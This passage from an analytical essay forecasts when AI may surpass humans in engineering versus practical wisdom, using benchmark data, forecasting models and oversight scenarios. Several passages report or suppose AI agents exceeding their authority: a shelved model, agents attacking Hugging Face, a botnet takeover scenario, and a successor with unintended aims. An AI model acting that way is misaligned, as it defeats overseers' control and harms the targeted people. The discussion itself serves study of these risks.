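| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Community and social service | 2,015 | 61.5% | 11.2 hours | −0.24 |

AI was not clearly better at engineering than at management, and it did better at social service than at either. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job type, but it also had few ratings. On this evidence, the models were improving broadly and had no special lead in engineering.

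But the tasks test only a small part of practical wisdom. The models answered each one in at most 700 words, and a rater judged how good the answer looked. A model could write an acceptable plan for closing a department without having to decide whether to close it, tell the staff, or deal with the consequences. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes work that depends on opening files, using software or talking repeatedly with other people. The engineering tasks had the same limits, so the study mostly compares writing about engineering with writing about management.

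They suggest that the slope of the curve may reflect how many steps of a task depend on earlier steps. If that is right, long-term responsibility could resemble METR's software tasks more than these short texts, because a director's decisions in March limit what is possible in October. AI might then become able to handle a year of responsibility more abruptly than the study implies. But a director can often correct a mistake before it ruins the year.

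The study has another limitation, which follows from Barak's argument. An average over thousands of tasks would be smooth even if AI had mastered each one suddenly, as long as it mastered them at different times. The results are therefore good evidence against a jump in most office tasks at once between 2023 and 2025, but weaker evidence about any single ability. The data also include no models from 2026.

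### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest candidate for a jump since then is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar abstract environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, the best score was about 0.5% when it released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September with the benchmark's neutral software. The best score thus rose 62 percentage points in under six months, compared with about ten points in fifteen months on the MIT tasks.

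This result deserves more weight than a rapid rise on a coding test would, because learning what to do in a strange environment is useful for almost any work. A sudden improvement in it might therefore raise engineering and practical judgement together. The result is also a reason not to extrapolate from 2025, since a forecaster who saw only the March score would have had little reason to expect 62.7% by September.

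There are several reasons not to treat the gain as a general jump. The benchmark was new, so the gain had no earlier trend to exceed. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. The July result also shows that AI didn't cover the whole distance in one step.

The software around the model affected the score about as much as the change of model did. Astra scored 99.9% with specialised software, 37 points higher than with the neutral software, and the gain from Opus 5 to Astra was about 33 points. Better software can therefore close part of the remaining gap on such a test without any change to the network, perhaps by helping the model keep track of what it has learned.

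Other measures from the same months rose much more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI-3. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own doubled between March and October, which is still fast. Conduct did not improve to match, since OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorised scope. The best recent example of a rapid gain therefore seems to have been confined to a particular kind of task.

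A jump in both engineering and practical wisdom within weeks is possible, but nothing in these measurements resembles one. They fit a rapid general rise over a few years better. If that happens, whether AI passes humans in both abilities at about the same time will depend mainly on how far it still has to go in each when the rise begins.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The main reason to think AI progress could become less gradual is that AI may take over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and some researchers expect such systems to set off this loop. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to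 Superintelligence* claims that hundreds of millions of AGIs could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

In Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key issue is the return on reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence. A simple model shows why. Suppose the first round of AI research done by AI produces a gain of 1, and each later round produces k times the gain of the round before. The total after many rounds is

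1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Suppose AI improves AI in repeated rounds, and each round's gain is k times the previous one's. If k is less than 1, the total gain approaches 1 / (1 − k) times the first round's gain. That is double the first gain when k is 0.5 and five times it when k is 0.8, so the loop can exist and still give only a limited boost. If k is more than 1, each round gains more than the last until something else, such as computing power, runs out. The loop's speed also depends on how long each round takes, and training a large model or running an experiment takes time even if AI does all the thinking.

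Christiano doubts that reaching a k above 1 would be a dramatic moment. He expects AI to help with more and more of the research while people still contribute to the rest, so progress would speed up over years. He also expects AI systems to do this research much as people do, in small steps with a lot of trial and error, so other companies could copy the improvements.

#### Whether the loop needs good judgement

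An AI that is strong in engineering but weak in judgement might not speed up research much. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spend 70% of their time writing code and running experiments and 30% deciding which experiments are worth running. If AI does the engineering ten times as fast and people make the decisions at the old speed, the same research takes 37% of the original time (0.07 + 0.30), so it goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, research would go only 3.3 times as fast.

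To go much faster, AI would have to make the decisions as well. The agents that attempted unpublished research did all the engineering but decided badly, abandoning promising lines of work with most of their time left. If that weakness persists, the loop can't run at full speed until AI has better research judgement. Some people conclude that AI would already have both abilities when any real explosion began.

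This goes too far, for two reasons. First, a merely competent AI engineer that can run thousands of experiments might not need unusual insight into which are promising, because much of recent progress has come from making models larger and refining methods that already worked. Second, research judgement is much narrower than practical wisdom. Knowing which experiment will lower a model's error rate doesn't require knowing whether a town should build a footbridge, or when an agent should refuse to join its peers in breaking into another company.

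The loop would also improve some abilities faster than others. AI systems doing research by trying thousands of changes need a quick way to tell which ones helped, so they would make the fastest progress on work that a program can check, which includes much of engineering. Faster AI research could therefore first produce a jump in engineering alone, which would lengthen the interval unless the gains soon carried over to judgement. If progress in both abilities accelerated, the interval would shorten in calendar time.

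Evidence from 2026 shows that AI is rapidly automating research tasks, but not that it can do research without people. In October, OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, so the company relied heavily on its staff. If the agents' success rate keeps rising as fast as it has since March, the remaining human work could shrink within a year or two. Forecasters would then learn how much of that work required judgement.

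### A successor that is also wise

Lee describes another route to practical wisdom, in which a first AGI that is a good engineer but has poor judgement might build a second that is much wiser. Lee's conjecture about the first AGI would still be correct, strictly speaking, but the interval between AI surpassing humans in engineering and in practical wisdom might last only as long as it took to build the second.

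A builder can create something with an ability the builder lacks. Programmers who play chess badly have written programs that beat every human player, and evolution, which has no judgement, produced human judgement. But chess programs can be improved by checking whether they win, and evolution had hundreds of thousands of years in which poor judgement could be fatal. An AI engineer trying to build a wiser successor in a few months needs some other way to tell which of its candidates is wise.

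Suppose an AI builds 100 candidate successors and keeps the one that scores highest on a test of wisdom. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the winner's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Its expected advantage in actual wisdom is 2.5 times the correlation between the test and wisdom. If that correlation is 0.9, the winner should be about 2.3 standard deviations wiser than average, but if it is 0.3, only about 0.75 (both correlations are invented). In the second case, most of the high score comes from something else, such as writing persuasively or guessing which answers score well. Building more candidates wouldn't solve the problem, because the best one's expected score rises slowly with their number and the correlation stays the same.

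The successor could also be capable but have the wrong aims. Lee suggests that the first AGI might cause this by making unwise mistakes. For example, an AGI with poor judgement could reward candidate successors for their results and neglect how they got them. The successor might then understand people and their institutions extremely well and use that understanding for ends nobody chose.

#### Who could tell that it is wise

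The first AGI is a poor judge of its successor's practical wisdom because it lacks that wisdom itself. It could still catch some errors, as copies of the model did when they reviewed the unpublished research papers, but those copies mixed serious faults with trivial ones. An AI that did the same when judging its successor might reject a wise candidate for minor flaws or accept a foolish one that had fixed them.

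People have the advantage of not sharing the AI's training, but they may be less wise than the system they are judging, as in any test of wisdom. The successor's explanation of its decisions is weak evidence of its wisdom, since a persuasive system with bad judgement could explain its decisions as well as a wise one. If people and the first AGI disagreed about the successor, no one could tell from the disagreement alone which of them was right.

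The results of the successor's decisions are a better test, but they take time to appear. Within months, it could build a record of forecasts and of small decisions with quick results. Assessors could also test whether it admits mistakes, asks before exceeding its authority and abandons failing projects. A good record would rule out many kinds of foolishness, but it wouldn't establish good judgement about decisions whose results take years to appear. The charity trial proposed earlier lasts a year, and its final ranking comes several years later. A faster AI can make decisions more quickly, but a town would take just as long to find out whether it needed the bridge.

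So AI could surpass people in practical wisdom within weeks of surpassing them in engineering, and people might not have good evidence of it until years later. Forecasters should say whether they are predicting when it will happen or when there will be good evidence that it has.

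## How to estimate the time between the two dates

To estimate the interval, a forecaster fixes a threshold for each ability, places AI's current performance on a scale that includes the threshold, and estimates how fast performance is rising. The time left until each crossing date is the remaining distance divided by the rate. The interval is the difference between the two times, and varying the assumptions shows which of them matter. Using the formula from the section on causes, with w for practical wisdom and e for engineering,

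interval = (H_w − A_w) / g_w − (H_e − A_e) / g_e

A positive interval means that engineering comes first, and a negative one means that practical wisdom does.

Forecasters already estimate the engineering date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when it will arrive from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers at leading AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts the uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder. He assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, so its rise from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

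| Assumption changed | Time to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| The threshold is an uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| The uplift today is only 1.04 | 44 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a figure from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. The starting point matters most here because it is so uncertain. Forecasters have no comparable estimate of the starting point, the rate or the threshold for practical wisdom, so that half of the calculation depends much more on guesswork.

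### When both abilities follow one index

Suppose that a single index, such as Epoch AI's, describes both abilities. AI's current level and rate of progress are then the same in both halves of the formula, which reduces to

interval = (H_w − H_e) / g

Suppose AI is at 160 on the index and gains 15 points a year, and the thresholds are 175 for engineering and 195 for practical wisdom. (The levels are invented, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses 15 points a year as the current growth rate of Epoch's index.) AI surpasses people in engineering after 12 months and in practical wisdom after 28, so the interval is 16 months. At 30 points a year, the times are 6 and 14 months, and the interval is 8 months. Faster progress shortens the interval but doesn't remove its cause, the 20-point difference between the thresholds.

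AI's current level cancels out of the formula. An unexpectedly good new model brings both dates forward by the same amount, so a forecaster shouldn't revise the interval every time a company releases one. The formula uses the rate of progress between the two crossing dates, which may differ from today's. If AI engineers sped up AI research so that the index gained the first 5 of the 20 points at 15 points a year and the other 15 at 30 points a year, the interval would be 10 months.

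The hardest part is placing practical wisdom on the index. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. A new test of judgement that every model fails would have the same problem, making the interval look too long. If the method put the threshold for practical wisdom 30 points above the one for engineering when the true difference was 20, the forecaster would predict 24 months instead of 16.

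### A measured case

Comparing computer use with software provides a partial check on this method. AI's time horizon was 50 times shorter in computer use than in software. That gap is 5.6 doublings, which at four months each put computer use about two years behind. METR estimated the same delay, but it derived both the gap and the delay from the same trends, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the forecast.

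The check also shows that an error in the doubling time can change the estimate more than a large error in the gap. METR put the gap at 40 to 100 times, which gives a delay of 21 to 27 months. The related software and reasoning domains had doubling times of two to six months, which would give a delay of 11 to 34 months. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to know whether such domains tend to catch up or stagnate, so a forecaster can only guess whether judgement will improve as fast as engineering.

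### When judgement improves more slowly

If the two abilities improve at different rates, the interval depends on how high the thresholds are. In METR's data, the time horizon on a mathematics contest doubled about every 3 months, while Tesla's self-driving measure doubled about every 20 months. If a forecaster doubled both thresholds, the interval would grow by about 17 months.

Some evidence suggests that judgement improves more slowly than engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AI agents completing software projects that would take people months. The same agents were weak in "taste" and "judgment", by which the author means making good calls in cases that aren't straightforward. They often chose the wrong priorities or stopped before trying any serious improvement. The author thinks judgement is improving substantially more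 slowly than agents' general abilities. One explanation he considers is that judgement comes mostly from the initial training on text, except in domains where developers do a lot of reinforcement learning. This initial training may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI overall.

Suppose that engineering is 15 points from its threshold and gains 15 points a year, so AI surpasses people in it after one year, and that practical wisdom is 20 points from its threshold (again, the distances are invented). If practical wisdom improves at the same rate, the interval is four months. If it improves at half to a third of that rate, AI needs between 2.7 and 4 years to surpass people in it, and the interval is between 20 months and three years. The interval here depends far more on the assumed rates than on the 5-point difference in distance.

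However, the author's impression dates from March 2026 and comes mainly from trying to automate research and software projects. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The test tasks had checkable answers, so they cover the part of judgement that developers can train most easily. The results are still a reason not to assume that the slower rate applies to every kind of judgement.

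### Adding uncertainty

A single interval doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. It is better to list several possible differences between the thresholds, give each a probability, and calculate the interval for each. The example uses invented probabilities and assumes that both abilities gain 15 points a year.

| Difference between thresholds | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20% | None |
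| 20 points | 50% | 16 months |
| 60 points | 30% | 48 months |

The mean interval is about 22 months, the median is 16, and the chance of an interval under a year is 20%. At 30 points a year, the median falls to 8 months and the chance of an interval under a year rises to 70%. Two forecasters who agree on the thresholds can therefore disagree about whether AI will surpass people in both abilities at "the same time".

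Uncertainty about the rate also lengthens the average interval. If the rate is equally likely to be 10 or 20 points a year, a difference of 20 points takes either 24 or 12 months, for an average of 18 months. Using the average rate of 15 points a year would give only 16 months.

The table leaves out two possibilities. Practical wisdom could come first, so some of the differences should be negative. AI might also never cross one or both thresholds. If there is only an 80% chance that it crosses both (also an invented number), the chance that it crosses them within a year of each other falls from 20% to 16%.

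#### Why the gap between two medians is not the median interval

Many published forecasts give a median date for each of several milestones, but subtracting one median from another usually makes the interval look too long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that AI surpasses people in engineering in one year and a 40% chance that it takes ten. Practical wisdom then takes another one or ten years, with the same probabilities and independently of how long engineering took. The median dates are one and eleven years away, a difference of ten years, but the median interval is only one year.

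| Engineering | Further time to practical wisdom | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 36% |
| One takes 1 year | The other takes 10 | 11 years | 48% |
| 10 years | 10 years | 20 years | 16% |

The median for engineering is one year and the median for practical wisdom is 11, but the median interval between the two dates is only one year, not ten. The time to practical wisdom is the time to engineering plus the interval, and either could be very long. The chance that at least one of them is very long is higher than the chance for either alone, which makes the median total much longer than either median.

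Forecasts of AI milestones often have this shape, with a long tail of late dates. In the Redwood Research post, for example, the median dates for two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but the median time between them is about 1.75 years if AI reaches the earlier one before 2035. Part of the difference comes from that condition, because progress in that forecast is expected to be faster when AI reaches the earlier milestone soon.

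The safest method is to simulate many possible futures, calculate the time between the two dates in each, and then take the median of those gaps. The AI Futures Project's model works this way, which also lets a forecaster link the two dates. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 17% of simulations, research taste improved fast enough that each doubling of AI's contribution to research took at most about 70% as long as the one before. The share was about 35% among simulations in which coding was automated in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link is real. He points out that if AI automates coding late, companies will have accumulated much more computing power by then, and later progress could be extremely fast.

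### What published forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project forecasts the most detailed sequence of milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes after the Automated Coder. It matches the best human researcher in research taste and makes all human AI researchers obsolete. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

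The first step in this sequence roughly matches the interval between engineering and judgement. In the project's model, the step's length depends on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. The first factor determines the distance in the formula, and the other two determine the rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate research taste from software engineering, so it can't be used to estimate the interval between them.

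The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder from Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. It also puts their TED-AI medians about 1.5 years earlier than the January ones in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which were December 2030 and January 2035. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The table's Metaculus figures come from the forecasting site's question list in July 2026.

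| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | TED-AI, about mid-2029 | 1 year |
| Lifland | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | TED-AI, about mid-2033 | 3 years |
| Surveyed experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, 2030 | AGI, 2050 | 20 years |
| Surveyed superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks, 2028 | AGI, 2047 | 19 years |
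| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", August 2028 | "First general AI system", October 2032 | 4 years |

The gaps of one and three years are closer to upper limits on the interval between engineering and practical wisdom than to estimates of it. TED-AI requires AI to match top experts at virtually everything. If practical wisdom is among those abilities, AI reaches that level in it by the time TED-AI arrives, and perhaps well before. The gaps also don't rule out practical wisdom coming before the Automated Coder. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, thinks it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will hold up the Automated Coder, in which case poor judgement would delay engineering too.

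In December 2025 Lifland also forecast the time between milestones directly, giving a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. Because superintelligence includes TED-AI, this implies at least a 60% chance that AI will match top experts in most kinds of judgement within three years of automating coding. The forecast can't be used to predict conduct, because a system can excel at every cognitive task and still exceed its authority.

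Since its August 2026 update, the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the project hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Companies paused some of their work in 2026, and governments could require longer pauses. A pause after AI crosses the first threshold but before it crosses the second would lengthen the interval, while an earlier pause would delay both dates equally.

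#### The survey's demanding definition

The survey's much larger gaps come partly from its definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. These occupations include those that depend on practical wisdom, but also every other desk job, so the AGI date depends on whichever is hardest for AI. The earlier milestone is far easier because it covers only software tasks of eight hours or more.

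The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the date AGI arrives. The 2050 median applies only if this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, the median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The conditional probability reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall median is in the 2050s or early 2060s. This estimate is rough because the median answers don't all come from the same person.

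The software milestone may also arrive much earlier than the panel expected. During the survey, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months. But METR may not be able to confirm that a model has reached eight hours, because the model's 50% horizon would probably exceed 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

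#### The Metaculus questions

The later Metaculus date comes from Anthony's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges use difficult questions to try to tell it from a person. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this definition because its robotics requirement could make it harder to satisfy than doing remote work, yet it doesn't cover long-term projects or original scientific insight. The four-year gap therefore reflects robotics and a harder set of tests more than judgement.

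Such forecasts can also be lopsided. In October 2025, the question's median was June 2033, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028, less than five years earlier, and a quarter after June 2045, 12 years later.

### Two questions that could be resolved

A forecast is easier to judge if people can check whether it came true. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how anyone would know that the Automated Coder had arrived, since companies may never have to choose between their engineers and AI. The Redwood Research post uses a similar standard called parity. AI reaches parity in a field when firing everyone who works in it would be better than going back to the AI of 2020. Parity is good for comparing abilities because it can apply equally to bridge design and to running charities, but nobody will make that choice, so it is hard to check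 when AI has reached parity.

Questions based on trials avoid this problem. For engineering, a forecaster could use this one:

> On what date did a developer release the first AI system to beat professional engineers in a published trial of at least 400 design briefs? An organisation independent of the developer must run the trial. For each brief, an engineer with at least five years' experience must produce a design without AI tools, using the same information as the AI. Reviewers who don't know who produced each design must accept more of the AI's designs than the engineers' designs. The AI may cost at most five times the engineers' fees.

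For practical wisdom, a matching question would be:

> On what date did a developer release the first AI system to beat experienced managers in a published trial of running small charities for a year? An organisation independent of the developer must run the trial. It must include at least 100 managers with five years' experience and no AI tools, and 100 copies of the AI that can't communicate with one another. All managers, human and AI, must have the same budget and the same written limits on their authority. Two years after the trial ends, trustees who don't know which managers were AI must rank the median AI above the median person. The AI must have exceeded its authority no more often than the people did, and cost no more than five times their pay.

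Both questions would count systems released before 2036 and trials published before 2040. If nobody runs a suitable trial for one of the questions, that question is void. If AI takes part in such trials and never wins, the answer is "after 2035".

The questions use release dates because the charity trial takes at least three years to produce a result, while the design trial could take a few months. If they used publication dates, the two dates would appear to be nearly three years apart even if one system met both thresholds on the day of its release. The organisers should also test some older systems, or the answer will depend on when they happened to begin testing.

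The number of briefs matters because chance can produce a small lead. If reviewers accept about 60% of the designs on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points with 400 briefs and 7 points with 100. A stricter question would require a lead of at least twice the standard error. The same rule would then have to apply to the charity trial, where chance could produce a much larger lead because there are only 100 managers.

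An easier alternative is to ask what a panel of experts will conclude, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI. But readers can mistake a forecast of other people's opinions for a forecast of the event. According to a comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the same panel's earlier results, the Institute revised its report after critics pointed out this kind of error.

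### Mistakes that can change the order

The most common mistake is to hold the two abilities to different standards. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that requiring 99% success instead of 50% shortens a time horizon by a factor of about 100, or 6.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, that is a difference of more than two years. Someone who requires 50% success in engineering but 99% in judgement would therefore date engineering more than two years earlier, even if AI were equally good at both.

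Small changes in how a question is worded can matter even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming people in every possible task, but 2116 for full automation of all occupations. A forecaster who took an engineering date from a question about tasks and a wisdom date from a question about occupations could get a gap of decades that has nothing to do with the two abilities.

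Comparing different summaries of a forecast causes a similar error. Several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates, but they compared the year it had once thought most likely with the date its new model gave when every input was set to its median. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year usually comes before the median. So using the most likely year for engineering and the median for practical wisdom would put engineering first even if the two forecasts were identical.

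AI could surpass people in engineering and in practical wisdom years apart even if the median dates for the two are the same. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI surpasses people in engineering in 2029 and in practical wisdom in 2033, and in the other the dates are reversed. Both abilities have the same distribution of dates, and the average interval is zero because the positive and negative values cancel out, but the dates are four years apart in both futures. The forecaster should therefore report the probability of each order and the typical length of the interval separately.

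Forecasters also tend to argue about the rate of progress when they really disagree about the threshold. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed similar doubling times for METR's time horizon, of 4 and 4.5 months. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, explained that their dates differ because Kokotajlo requires less reliability of an Automated Coder and thinks the tasks it must do are shorter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* similarly points out that someone can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think high scores mean less. The threshold for practical wisdom is even less clear, so two forecasters who disagree about the date should first check that they are predicting the same event.

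## What each order requires of oversight

Oversight is how people check, limit and correct what an AI system does. If AI surpasses people in engineering first, people have to supply the judgement it lacks. If it surpasses them in practical wisdom first, they have to decide how far to trust judgement that is better than their own. If it surpasses them in both at about the same time, they need to settle most of the rules beforehand.

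### If engineering comes first

People can still check much of an AI's work in this case, because they can run its programs and load-test the footbridges it designs. But a test only compares a design with a specification, and the specification may leave out something important. Suppose a water company asks an agent to cut the electricity its pumps use, and the agent writes software that lowers the water pressure at night. The software passes every test and saves money, and nobody notices that the pressure is too low to fight a fire until firefighters connect a hose.

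People should therefore decide what to build, what the specification must include and when to abandon a project. They should also make any decision that they couldn't reverse later. This limits how much of the AI's speed they can use. If a supervisor needs an hour to judge whether a design is worth building, an agent that produces forty designs a day creates about a week's work for one supervisor every day.

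The supervisor may also trust the agent too much. Morris and colleagues warn that people who see an AI do one thing brilliantly may overestimate how well it does everything else.

Knight Lee draws two conclusions from the idea of an AI that is a good engineer but a poor strategist. The first is that methods for containing an AI that may not share its developers' aims are more likely to work. The second is that such an AI could still take over the world. Lee thinks "a chatbot-like level of strategizing" might be enough if the AI could engineer self-replicating machines. It might also build a wiser successor with the wrong aims.

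Both conclusions can be right because they concern different kinds of harm. Being bad at strategy makes an AI less dangerous when a harmful plan has many steps and opponents who respond to each one. It gives little protection against a device that does its damage without further decisions. People should therefore ask how much planning it would take to do great harm with each new engineering ability.

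Lee also suggests a rule that self-replicating machines, which are still hypothetical, should download their replication instructions from a machine at a higher level and never copy their own. Errors in one machine's copy would then not pass to the machines it builds. Such a rule suits an AI with poor judgement because inspectors can check whether a design follows it without trusting the designer, but the rule does not stop builders from ignoring it.

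This order may give people some warning, since an AI with poor judgement makes visible mistakes. Seth Herd thought an early AGI might botch an attempt to take over and alert people in time to prevent a second, but he considered this "moderately unlikely". The attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI progress. The other is AI's growing role in building its successors.

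Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, agents with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The timescale is his guess, but the scenario illustrates a general problem with relying on warnings. People can learn from an AI's mistakes only while those mistakes are small enough to recover from.

#### A reckless system or a dependent specialist

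Morris and colleagues describe much the same uncertainty in terms of jaggedness. In their Golem Problem, a highly capable system that lacks common sense may pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. But a very uneven system may also be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several domains without people to fill the gaps. They think such a specialist is arguably less likely to escape human control than a system with even abilities. They leave it to future research to determine which patterns of abilities carry which of these two risks.

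The same AI can fit both descriptions, depending on what people let it do. An agent that writes excellent pump software but plans badly is a dependent specialist as long as an engineer installs its work. It is much closer to the Golem once it can change the live pumps itself. People can therefore make this order much safer by not giving an AI more authority just because its engineering has improved.

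For early warning, Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both an AI's fastest-growing abilities and the minimum across all its abilities. The fastest-growing abilities show what to protect. For example, a sudden improvement in finding software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before their defences are ready. A rise in the minimum makes it more likely that further abilities will reach dangerous levels. It may also mean the AI is becoming able to combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, which most complex catastrophic plans would require.

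### If practical wisdom comes first

If AI surpasses humans in practical wisdom first, people get good advice before anyone can build the most dangerous tools. A government could ask a wise AI whether to permit a new kind of laboratory while the engineering still depends on people, who work slowly and can refuse.

People have to decide whether to trust advice they can't evaluate. Suppose a council makes the right choice in 60% of yes-or-no decisions and its AI adviser in 80%, and their errors are independent (these numbers are invented). When the two disagree, the adviser is right 73% of the time, so a council that always overrules it gains nothing from having it. If the adviser is right in only half of all decisions, it is right in just 40% of disagreements, and the council should overrule it. The council therefore needs to know which kind of adviser it has, and with long-term decisions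 it may not find out for years.

The council can check some things sooner. It can score the adviser's forecasts and test whether the advice changes when irrelevant details in the question change. It can also ask another company's AI about the same decision, although agreement between the two is weak evidence if both were trained on much the same text. Until the adviser has a long record, the council can follow the adviser more readily where a mistake is reversible. For example, postponing a new bridge on an AI's advice is less risky than demolishing the old one.

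Toner tentatively suggests that AI advisers might matter a lot. When she asked the audience at an AI conference who used AI for advice on important things in their work or life, nearly everyone raised a hand. She thinks people may stay in positions of power while relying more and more on such advice, and wonders whether it would systematically change their decisions. One popular adviser with a slight bias could push thousands of decisions the same way without any formal authority.

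People should keep choosing the aims and the adviser, and should decide separately whether to let an AI act. Good advice is not enough evidence that an AI will behave well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised that they were exceeding their authority.

In this order, the AI itself could warn people if it recognised that a coming engineering ability was dangerous. The warning would help only if people believed it and could act on it.

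### If both come together

If AI surpasses humans in engineering and practical wisdom within the same few weeks, people will have little time to learn from weaker systems. An AI might then make its first serious errors when it is already as good an engineer as the professionals who would have to repair the damage.

There might be little warning in the workplace either. Morris and colleagues expect that uneven AI will tend to complement workers, who can do the tasks it does badly. A system with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. If that happened, employers would have little practice sharing decisions with AI before handing most of them over.

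Much of this danger comes from speed. If both abilities rose slowly and reached human level together, people could spend years studying all-round systems that were slightly worse than themselves. The kind of wisdom the AI has also matters. An AI with practical wisdom in the fuller sense, which includes acting well, would stay within its authority. The worst case is an AI that judges very well but has aims nobody intended, because people couldn't count on poor engineering or poor strategy to limit it.

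Before such a system existed, people would need to decide who could stop its use and tell everyone involved what evidence would justify starting again. Governments and companies would also have to decide which kinds of authority no AI may have until it has a record of good conduct. It would be hard to agree on this once the AI was useful to the people making the rules.

### Human–AI teams and protective uses

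Toner expects that if AI stays uneven, teams of people and AI will remain useful for quite a long time, because people can make up for what AI does badly. She would like more work on how to design such teams, including how much each side should trust the other.

What people contribute depends on whether AI surpasses them first in engineering or in practical wisdom. If engineering comes first, an engineer who used to write pump software instead decides what the software is for. If practical wisdom comes first, the engineer builds what the AI recommends. In either case, a team provides oversight only if its human members have enough time and information to say no.

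Toner also wants more discussion between people who understand how fast AI is improving and people with long experience of difficult practical work. This could help with specifications in particular, since someone who had worked with firefighters would probably have asked about water pressure at night.

She also recommends starting early on protective uses of AI, such as research on AI safety and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. If AI improves unevenly, these may be among the abilities that lag, so she wants people to push them forward now. Waiting for better systems might make sense if AI improved evenly.

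Her argument is easier to act on in cyberdefence than in safety research. A program can check whether a software fix stops a known attack, so developers can train AI for that part of cyberdefence with the methods they already use for code. However, an AI that is good at finding flaws can also help attackers. Safety research is harder because someone has to judge whether the evidence shows that a powerful system is safe. If engineering comes first, researchers will probably get help running experiments long before they get reliable help interpreting them.

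### Improving AI's judgement on purpose

Wei Dai, who argues that philosophy may lag behind technology, wants people to work directly on closing that gap. His first plan was to make AIs better at philosophy, so that aligned AIs could help people align the next generation of AIs. He expects that AIs will by default be too bad at philosophy to do this, and he fears that improving them may be too hard.

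In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argues that people are also terrible at strategy, that AIs may be too, and that bad strategy may be a greater danger than bad philosophy. People who were good at strategy but bad at philosophy could realise that they might be missing important risks and slow down, while those who were good only at philosophy might avoid philosophical mistakes and still make disastrous decisions.

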